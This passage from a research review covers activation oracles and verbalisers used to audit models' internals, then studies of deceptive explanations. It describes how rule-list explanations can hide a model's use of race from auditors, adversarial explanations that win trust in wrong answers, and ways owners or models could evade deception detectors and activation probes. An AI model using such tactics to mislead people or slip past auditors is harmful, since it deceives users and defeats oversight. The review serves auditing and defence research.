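A description with many errors could still be useful if it helped a reader reject false accounts of what the model had processed. Denamganaï tested this with the published autoencoders for two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, on just under 100 conversations each. For each conversation, a language model wrote a short true account of one aspect, such as what the user had asked for, and up to eight fluent false versions with one or two facts changed. A language model acting as judge then read the autoencoder's description and picked the account that fitted it best.

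The wording of some lineups reveals the answer, so Denamganaï repeated the test with descriptions of other conversations and used that result as a floor. If the floor is 0.60 and a perfect score is 1, the right description can add at most 0.40. A judge who scores 0.70 with it has improved by 0.10 of that 0.40, a gain of 25%.

With the descriptions, the judge's gain was 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma, compared with 92–100% when it read the conversation itself. Matching a description to its conversation was much easier, with gains of 58–74% for Qwen. The descriptions therefore identify the subject well but contain little that distinguishes a true account from a similar but false one. This fits the training objective, which doesn't require descriptions to rule anything out.

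Conventions known only to the two networks don't explain the result. For Qwen, a reconstructor from a different autoencoder ranked the descriptions just as well as the one trained with the verbaliser. Gemma's verbaliser and reconstructor did share some conventions that an outside reader missed, but even that reconstructor gained at most 28%.

Denamganaï also tested the verbaliser on one fact about the model's own processing: whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. Denamganaï checked this by running the model again without the hint. A simple linear classifier could detect the hint's influence from the activations, but the verbaliser's descriptions never mentioned the hint. This failure is more serious than a wrong name, because readers cannot tell from the conversation alone whether the hint mattered.

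### Models that answer questions about activations

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer questions about activations instead of describing them freely. An activation oracle receives one or more activations and a question, such as "Is this sentiment positive?" Its training set contains about a million examples with known answers. In these examples, the oracle answers questions about the instructions a model received, answers yes-or-no questions about a text, or gives the words just before or after the activations.

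Unlike an autoencoder, the oracle is therefore trained to give true answers, but only to questions that researchers can already answer, and it has to generalise to the rest. Karvonen and colleagues tested this on models that had learned a secret word and would give hints about it without naming it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. They also trained models on facts about invented people and gave the oracle activations from a prompt that contained only a person's name. It answered questions such as "What is this person's favorite food?" correctly about 14% of the time for the open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. The untrained open models scored about 5%.

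These scores show that oracles can recover information absent from the text, but most of their answers to hard questions are wrong. An oracle can also invent an answer suggested by the question. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned a verbaliser into an oracle and asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, it produced an unrelated theory about memorable brand names. Rewording a question changed the scores by up to 10%.

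In Denamganaï's lineups for Gemma, an oracle's answers gave the judge a gain of 19%, slightly below the autoencoder's. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the oracle, because its only prompt was "Describe this text." and the activations came from a layer it wasn't trained on. Asking it directly about the disputed facts might have worked better.

### Can an oracle tell when it is right?

Frequent errors would matter less if the oracle gave a reliable measure of its confidence. Karvonen and colleagues note that their oracle often answers even when its confidence is low, because it was not trained to express doubt. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared five ways of measuring confidence on four oracles, using 20 secret words and 6,000 samples for each combination.

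A confidence score is well calibrated if answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The table compares three of the methods: asking the oracle for a number from 0 to 100, asking the same question 20 times and counting how often the most common answer appears, and scoring each of the 20 candidate words directly.

| Model | Correct in free text | Error of stated number | Error of agreement over 20 answers | Correct when scoring candidates | Error when scoring candidates |
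|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 0.58 | 0.06 | 65% | 0.08 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 0.75 | 0.15 | 53% | 0.08 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 0.78 | 0.18 | 59% | 0.09 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 0.56 | 0.13 | 55% | 0.13 |

The oracles' stated confidence was no help in telling right answers from wrong ones. The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" almost every time and was right 22% of the time, which accounts for its error of 0.78. On Qwen3.6-27B, stated confidence averaged higher for wrong answers than for right ones. In one pair of samples where the secret word was "blue", the oracle stated 100% confidence in both a right and a wrong answer, while agreement over 20 answers was 75% for the right one and 10% for the wrong one.

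Agreement measures how stable an answer is, and a stable answer can be wrong. Still, with the default amount of randomness, a right answer had a higher agreement score than a wrong one in 72–89% of random pairs, depending on the oracle.

Scoring the candidates improved accuracy as well as calibration. In free text, most wrong answers weren't any of the 20 words. The oracle wrote "secret" or "password", often repeating a word from the question. Given the list, it chose the right word in a third to a half of these cases. A wrong answer in free text therefore doesn't mean that the activation lacked the information or that the oracle couldn't use it. But scoring requires a list of possible answers, which an auditor looking for an unknown problem doesn't have. If the list omits the right answer, the oracle will pick a wrong one.

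### Specialist training can make an oracle worse

In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found that oracles were worse at naming a model's secret word when they had been trained on activations from that same model. They trained oracles on versions of Qwen3-8B, each of which had learned one of five words. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original model named the secret word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret word and 35% for those trained on a model with the same word.

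An oracle trained on a model with the secret word "leaf" did badly on "leaf" but could still name most of the other secret words. When Bersia and Gaintseva gave it activations from a model with two secret words, "leaf" and "moon", it gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one. A linear classifier could still find the missing word in the oracle's own activations. Switching off what the oracle had learned in its middle layers partly restored the answer, so the failure seems to arise where the oracle turns information into words.

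The experiments don't establish why this happens. One possible reason is that a word that leaves the same trace in every training example doesn't help to answer any of the training questions, so the oracle may learn to ignore it. Carthage disappeared from the autoencoder's descriptions for the same reason. The experiments cover one model and five words, and the gap was much smaller for models that had learned to refuse questions about the word. For now, auditors have some reason to prefer an oracle trained on the original model, or at least to compare its answers with those of the specialist.

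### Rewarding true descriptions

If the training objective ignores truth, an obvious remedy is to make it reward truth too. One attempt started from an autoencoder for Qwen3.6-27B whose descriptions made specific claims that were unsupported by the text about 90% of the time. The reconstructor still relied heavily on these false details. Replacing names, numbers and quotations with others of the same kind lowered the share of variance explained by 22 percentage points, while rewriting the topics and style lowered it by only 7. A wrong name can still help the reconstructor if it is typical of that kind of text.

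The new reward included the share of names and numbers in the description that also appeared in the source text. After 800 more training steps, this share rose from 12% to 42%, and the variance explained rose from 41.3% to 41.9%. At least in this model, names and numbers became more accurate without making reconstruction worse. But the reward measures only matching words, so a description could name the right person and still make a false claim about her. As with counterfactual training, the score is also no longer independent evidence, because the model was trained to raise it.

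*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) separates reading an activation from answering a question. In its method, AVPO, one model first tries to reconstruct the source text from the activation without seeing any question. A second model, whose weights stay fixed during training, then answers the question using only the reconstructed text. If the answer is wrong, a user can check whether the reconstructed text was missing the necessary information.

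To train the first model, they generate eight reconstructions of each text and score them. The score depends 35% on whether the second model can answer a question about the gist, 35% on whether it can answer one about a detail, and 30% on matching names and numbers. Training then makes the better reconstructions more likely and the worse ones less likely. When a small Qwen model read the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, the average score on questions about gist and detail rose from 0.39 to 0.62. An activation oracle scored 0.42, and the best rival scored 0.49.

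In a test on 250 one-sentence summaries of patient notes, AVPO produced an invented patient name in 10% of cases, compared with 87–99% for three methods that answer questions directly from activations. But it produced the correct name in only 3% of cases, compared with 1–9% for the others. It mostly avoids false names by leaving names out, which is an improvement for a doctor who might otherwise act on a wrong one.

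The extra training made other details less accurate. The model gave the patient's sex correctly in 96% of cases before the training and in 70% after it, the same as a baseline with no information about the patient. The outputs also became repetitive. On the main test set, the share of outputs in which at least half of the four-word sequences were repeats rose from under 1% to 28%.

Both remedies use the source text to judge whether a description is correct, so they can teach a model to report what another model has read. They provide no way to check reports of what that model did with the text, such as whether a hint changed its answer. Denamganaï checked this by running the model with and without the hint, and pairs of runs like these could perhaps provide training examples too.

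## Written explanations that make people trust wrong answers

People who ask a language model for advice mostly want to know whether its answer is right, more than how the model reached it. A fluent explanation can persuade them of a wrong answer even if the explanation is faithful, because the model's actual reasons may be bad. Several experiments have therefore measured what people believe after reading an explanation, instead of whether the explanation matches the model's actual reasons.

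### Leaving out the feature that matters

One simple kind of written explanation is a short list of if-then rules that imitates a model's decisions. Researchers usually judge such a list by its fidelity, or how often it gives the same decision as the model. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, showed that a list can have very high fidelity and still leave out the features that would make people reject the model.

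They divide features into those people want a model to use, those people want it to ignore and those people don't mind about. They assume people will trust a model if its explanation includes the wanted features, omits the unwanted ones and has high enough fidelity. An explanation is misleading if it leads people to a different verdict than they would reach by seeing the model itself.

An explanation can swap one feature for another that always matches it, like the two pixels described earlier that have the same brightness in every real image. The explanation can then have 100% fidelity even if it uses only an acceptable feature and the model uses only an unacceptable one.

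Real features are seldom exact duplicates, but Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that a close match is enough. There is always a rule list without the unwanted features that disagrees with the model in at most this share of cases:

e + 2r + a

Here e is how often the best unrestricted rule list disagrees with the model, and r is how often the best acceptable model disagrees with the original model. The last term, a, is the fidelity lost by using only acceptable features to explain that acceptable model. If e and a are 1% and r is 2%, the total is 6%, so an explanation can mislead anyone who is satisfied with 94% fidelity. The term r is small when other features, such as a postcode, largely reveal a person's race.

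To test this on people, Lakkaraju and Bastani used records of about 32,000 defendants whom American courts had released on bail. They recruited 47 law students who all had at least some familiarity with bail decisions. The students said a model should most clearly ignore race and gender, and they named past jail terms and missed court dates as the most relevant features. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender but neither of the two most relevant features. They showed 41 of the students either the model's own rules or one of three explanations, and asked each student whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

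| What the student saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | Included | Omitted | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation | Included | Included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation | Omitted | Omitted | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation | Omitted | Included | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten people, so the difference between 70% and 88% means little. But the gap between the lists that mentioned race and gender and the lists that didn't is too large to be chance. The students had even read a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. To hide a bias from LIME and SHAP, an owner has to build a special model, but this deception only requires choosing among accurate-looking summaries of an ordinary one.

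### Arguing for a wrong answer

A language model can write a separate argument for each answer, which gives an attacker more ways to mislead people than a list of rules does. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) define an adversarial explanation attack as one that changes only how the explanation presents a wrong answer, so that people keep trusting it. The model, the question and the displayed answer stay the same. The attacker could be someone who controls the text that a hospital's decision-support tool shows to doctors, but not the model behind it.

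They measure the effect with the trust miscalibration gap:

ΔT = average trust in adversarial explanations − average trust in benign explanations

In the experiment, people rate their trust in answers from 1 to 7. A benign explanation supports a right answer, and an adversarial one supports a wrong answer. The gap is the trust rating for wrong answers minus the rating for right ones, so zero means that people trust both equally, and a positive gap means that they trust the wrong answers more.

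Fan and colleagues varied four features of the explanations, giving 126 possible combinations. The reasoning could, for example, be step by step, use an analogy or cover what would have changed the answer. The evidence could be citations and statistics, equations, or nothing beyond the model's own account. The style was neutral, flattering or sympathetic, and the format was plain text or text with visual emphasis.

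The 205 participants came from an American university and an online crowd-work site. Each saw 40 exam-style questions, 10 with a right answer and 30 with a wrong one. The language model Llama 3.3 wrote explanations of two to five sentences, and the researchers discarded the least convincing. After each question, participants rated their trust and said what they based it on.

People said they had relied on the explanation about 65% of the time. In those cases, trust averaged 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones. When they said they had relied on their own knowledge, the averages were 4.47 and 5.76.

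Fan and colleagues emphasise the first comparison and describe trust as nearly identical, but this comparison leaves out the cases in which people used their own knowledge, where they were most likely to notice an error. Over all questions, trust was 0.37 points higher for right answers. This difference is small on a seven-point scale, which supports the main worry, but Fan and colleagues also refer to a positive gap when the overall gap is negative by their own definition. The experiment also had no group that saw answers without explanations, so it can't show how much of the trust, if any, came from the explanations.

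The averages hide large differences between subjects:

| Questions | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 |

In medicine and business, people trusted wrong answers more than right ones. They also trusted wrong answers more on hard questions, by 0.2 points. On easy questions they trusted right answers more, with trust at 4.98 for right answers and 3.69 for wrong ones. Fan and colleagues think people defer to an explanation when they can't check the answer. The questions may also contribute, since multiple-choice exam writers try to make wrong options sound plausible.

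Younger and less educated people distinguished least between right and wrong answers. The gap, meaning the average trust rating for wrong answers minus the average for right ones, was −0.14 for people aged 18 to 24 and around −0.6 for those aged 45 to 64. It was −0.19 for people without a bachelor's degree and −0.56 for those with one. People with high initial trust in AI were better than most at telling the two apart by the paper's own measure, since they rated wrong answers 4.61 and right answers 5.78 on average, a gap of −1.17. Fan and colleagues still count them among the most vulnerable because of their high rating for wrong answers.

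Explanations were most convincing when they read like the work of an expert. Citations and statistics increased trust in nearly every subject, and a neutral tone generally worked better than flattery or sympathy. Format mattered little outside mathematics. The paper also ranks the individual combinations, but if the ratings were spread evenly, each combination received only about 49 for wrong answers and 16 for right ones, too few for a reliable ranking.

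Participants' trust fell slightly over the 40 questions, by 0.005 points per question. Fan and colleagues also report that trust fell to about 2 after ten detected attacks in a row. But they count an attack as detected whenever someone gives a wrong answer a trust rating of 3 or less. Anyone with ten detections in a row had therefore been giving low ratings all along, so the drop may show only that some participants were suspicious from the start, not that catching bad explanations made them more careful.

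### Deceptive and honest explanations of the news

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, compared AI labels with and without explanations, which Fan and colleagues did not do. Their 589 participants each rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI system then labelled each headline true or false, and the participants could revise their ratings. About half of the participants saw only the label, and the rest also saw an explanation written by GPT-3, an early large language model. Roughly half of the labels were wrong, and the explanations given with those labels supported the wrong answer.

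In the paper, a wrong label without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and a deceptive explanation raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, the wrong label lowered belief by 1.72 points, and the deceptive explanation lowered it by another 0.72. Explanations therefore made the deception stronger, but the label alone accounted for most of the change in belief.

The better-known result is that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. The measure counts movement in either direction, and people who are already partly right have more room to move in the wrong direction. Someone who rates a false headline at 2 can move down by only 1 point after an honest explanation, but up by 3 after a deceptive one. The result therefore doesn't mean that lies are more convincing than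 the truth. Danry and colleagues also had not planned this comparison in advance.

*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports 1,192 participants because it includes a second experiment with trivia. It mislabels one of its published examples, treating the statement that an aircraft's black box is black as true and the correct explanation, that the box is bright orange, as deceptive.

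People who did well on a test of careful thinking were no better protected from the deceptive explanations. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline were slightly more likely to believe a false one after reading a deceptive explanation. This seems to conflict with Fan and colleagues' finding that people who used their own knowledge were harder to fool, but people can feel knowledgeable about a topic without knowing the answer to a particular question, which they would need to check an explanation.

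An explanation is logically valid when its reasons, if true, would establish its conclusion. For example, "The company is very popular" does not establish that the company plans to expand, even if it is true. People believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the deceptive explanation was invalid than when it was valid. For true headlines, there was no clear difference.

### Can people tell right answers from wrong ones?

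Making people trust an AI system more is an improvement if the added trust is mostly in right answers. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, using difficult questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished secondary school, so they could follow an explanation but could seldom solve the problem themselves. Each judged eight answers from the language model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

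The researchers divided the participants into five groups of 25. One group saw only the answers. A second also saw the reasoning trace, which is the text the model produces before it answers, and a third saw a summary of the trace. The last two groups saw an explanation that a language model wrote afterwards. For one group it argued for the answer, and for the other it gave arguments for and against, which Palod and colleagues call a dual explanation.

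| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Summary of the reasoning trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether or not they are right, and that only dual explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures only partly support this. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of both kinds of answer, but much more for the right ones. The full trace raised acceptance of right answers and did not change acceptance of wrong ones, so people who saw it distinguished between the two just as well as people who saw a dual explanation.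 The summary raised acceptance of right answers and reduced acceptance of wrong ones, as the dual explanation did, but by less.

The paper defines false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was 47.3% for people who saw only the answers and between 40.9% and 43.9% for everyone else. The paper says that traces and one-sided arguments increased false trust compared with no explanation, but by its own definition both reduced it.

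The samples are too small to support firm conclusions. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so chance alone could easily produce a 7-point difference like the one between the dual explanation and no explanation. The evidence that explanations increased acceptance of right answers by about 14 points is somewhat stronger. Dual explanations look promising because people who saw them accepted wrong answers least often, but this experiment doesn't show that only dual explanations work.

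Two smaller results suggest where explanations do harm. People who said they already knew the solution judged 80.0% of answers correctly when they saw the answer alone, but only 61.5% with a dual explanation. The argument against a right answer may have made some of them doubt what they knew. People who found a reasoning trace helpful accepted 86.7% of the answers that came with one, but only 55.8% of their judgements were correct.

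In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment with a less alarming result. Their 320 participants predicted whether people earned more than a certain income, or whether students would pass a course. All saw GPT-4o's prediction, and some also saw an explanation that the researchers had asked the model to make neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive.

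Neither the explanations nor their tone clearly affected the accuracy of people's decisions, although the researchers had expected persuasive explanations to reduce it. Neutral explanations led people to follow the AI more often than predictions alone did. Extremely persuasive explanations had a weaker effect, perhaps because people found the language exaggerated. In an exploratory analysis, much of the additional agreement was with wrong predictions, which may be why relying more on a fairly accurate model did not improve people's decisions.

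The participants had more information than those in the other experiments. They could see the facts about each person, and after every decision they learned whether they had been right. The explanations were also honest, in the sense that the model wrote them to support its own prediction. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about deliberate attacks, but it suggests that more forceful explanations aren't necessarily more effective. All of these experiments used models that are now well behind the best, and newer models may write more persuasive explanations.

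Showing the model's reasoning can also lead people to ignore what they know. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants had a crucial piece of information and were told that the AI lacked it. They still agreed with the AI more often when they saw its reasoning (81–82%) than when they didn't (77.3%). Brief reasoning raised agreement as much as long reasoning did. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) planted errors in a model's reasoning and found that trust depended mostly on whether people agreed with the model's conclusion. People who agreed noticed fewer of the errors.

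### Defences that depend on the reader

None of these experiments tested a defence against someone trying to get round it. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, for example, a language model wrote both sides of the dual explanation, and nobody had set it up to mislead. An attacker who controlled the explanations could make the objections weak. This might be worse than a one-sided argument, because readers would think they had heard the case against the answer. To prevent this, a model outside the attacker's control would have to write the objections, and it would sometimes talk people out of right answers.

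Lakkaraju and Bastani let six of their law students question the bail model instead of reading a fixed explanation. The students could ask how it treated defendants of different races, for example, and the software would produce rules for each group. Only one of the six trusted the model. The result is encouraging, but the sample is tiny. This defence also works only if people think of the right question and the model's owner doesn't control the software that answers it, because an owner who did could leave race out of the answers as well.

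Fan and colleagues propose, but have not tested, software that checks every figure and citation in an explanation and marks those it can't verify. An attacker who knew of the check could cite real sources that don't support the answer. Danry and colleagues recommend teaching people to spot invalid arguments, but an attacker could instead use a valid argument from false premises.

The two checks are stronger together. A valid argument from true premises cannot have a false conclusion, so an explanation of a wrong answer must fail at least one check. But few real explanations are strict proofs. A doctor's reasons, for example, make a diagnosis likely but not certain. An attacker can mislead without failing either check by citing true facts that favour one diagnosis and omitting those that favour another.

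### Software that looks for deception

If people are poor at noticing deception, software may do better. *Deceptive AI Explanations* (Schneider, Meske and Vlachos, 2022) compared people and software using classifiers that sort film reviews and scientific abstracts. The explanations were highlights on the words that had supported each decision, not written text.

The researchers first tested people on the film reviews. In some cases, they reversed the classifier's decision and highlighted the words that supported the reversed decision, such as the harshest words in a favourable review. They recruited 200 people and excluded 60 who had answered too quickly or always given the same answer. The remaining 140 rated how much they agreed that the classification was correct on a scale from 1 to 5, averaging 3.74 for unaltered cases and 3.58 for reversed ones. The difference is statistically significant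 but too small to help anyone judge a single case.

The researchers also altered the highlights themselves, by removing certain words or randomly raising or lowering each word's score. They trained neural networks to detect deception, using examples labelled honest or deceptive. The networks were right more than 80% of the time on fairly small alterations and more than 90% on large ones, but seldom more than 60% on the smallest, compared with 50% for guessing.

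An accuracy of 80% is less useful if deception is rare, because most of the detector's alarms will be false. Suppose 1 in 100 explanations is deceptive and the detector is right about 80% of both kinds. Out of 10,000 explanations, it flags 80 of the 100 deceptive ones and 1,980 of the 9,900 honest ones, so about 96% of its alarms are false. The detector would be better at judging an owner from many explanations than at judging a single explanation.

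Because labelled examples of deception are hard to get, Schneider and colleagues also developed a check that doesn't need them. The auditor trains several similar classifiers on the decisions that the owner reports, then tests whether the owner's highlights differ from these classifiers' highlights more than the classifiers' highlights differ from one another. If a word's honest score is a, randomly changing it by up to a fraction k in either direction adds a²k²/3 to the average squared difference. Suppose a is 1 and honest classifiers typically differ from their average by 0.2, which gives a squared difference of 0.04. Changes of up to 80% add 0.21, which stands out clearly, while changes of up to 20% add only 0.013.

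An owner who knew of this check could keep the alterations within the normal variation between classifiers. That would limit how much the owner could hide, but using a feature can be illegal even if its score is small. Omitting one important word is also easier to detect than omitting several minor ones with the same total score, so an owner whose model relied on many weak signs of gender would be harder to catch.

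Some deception cannot be detected from the decisions and explanations alone. Schneider and colleagues prove that if an owner always calls cats dogs and dogs cats, and gives matching explanations, nobody can detect this without knowing what cats and dogs are. They also prove that leaving a feature out of an explanation is detectable if two cases differ only in that feature and receive different decisions. Race is such a feature in Lakkaraju and Bastani's bail model. If two women differ only in race, and both have a previous felony and an active case, live with a partner and earn less than $70,000, the model calls the woman who is African American not risky and the woman who is not African American risky. Any explanation that omits race must therefore be wrong about one of them.

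An auditor who can query the model can create such pairs instead of waiting to find them. This test is harder to evade than a trained detector, because the owner must change the model's decisions and not just its explanations. The owner could still replace race with postcode, which would pass the test and keep much of the bias. The owner could also try to recognise the auditor's queries. Schneider and colleagues expect liars and detectors to keep adapting to each other, and recommend that laws give auditors access to the model.

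Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, had a language model rewrite deceptive statements. A classifier trained to detect deception then judged the rewritten statements truthful. A detector that uses only the text of an explanation is likely to have the same weakness.

Reading the model's activations avoids this problem, because rewording an explanation afterwards would not change the activations that produced it. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers called probes to tell from a model's activations whether it was arguing deceptively for a wrong answer. The probes did no better than chance on the smallest models, which had 1.5 billion parameters. They were right 70–80% of the time on models with more than 7 billion parameters, and over 90%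 of the time on versions trained to reason. An owner could try to train the model so that a probe no longer worked, but Boxo and colleagues found between 20 and nearly 100 separate directions in the activations that indicated deception, so hiding one of them would not be enough.

Probes need access to the model that wrote the explanation, which an auditor won't have if the attacker used a different one. They are also meant to detect deception, so they may miss an honest mistake, even though the model's explanation of it could persuade people as effectively as a deliberate lie.
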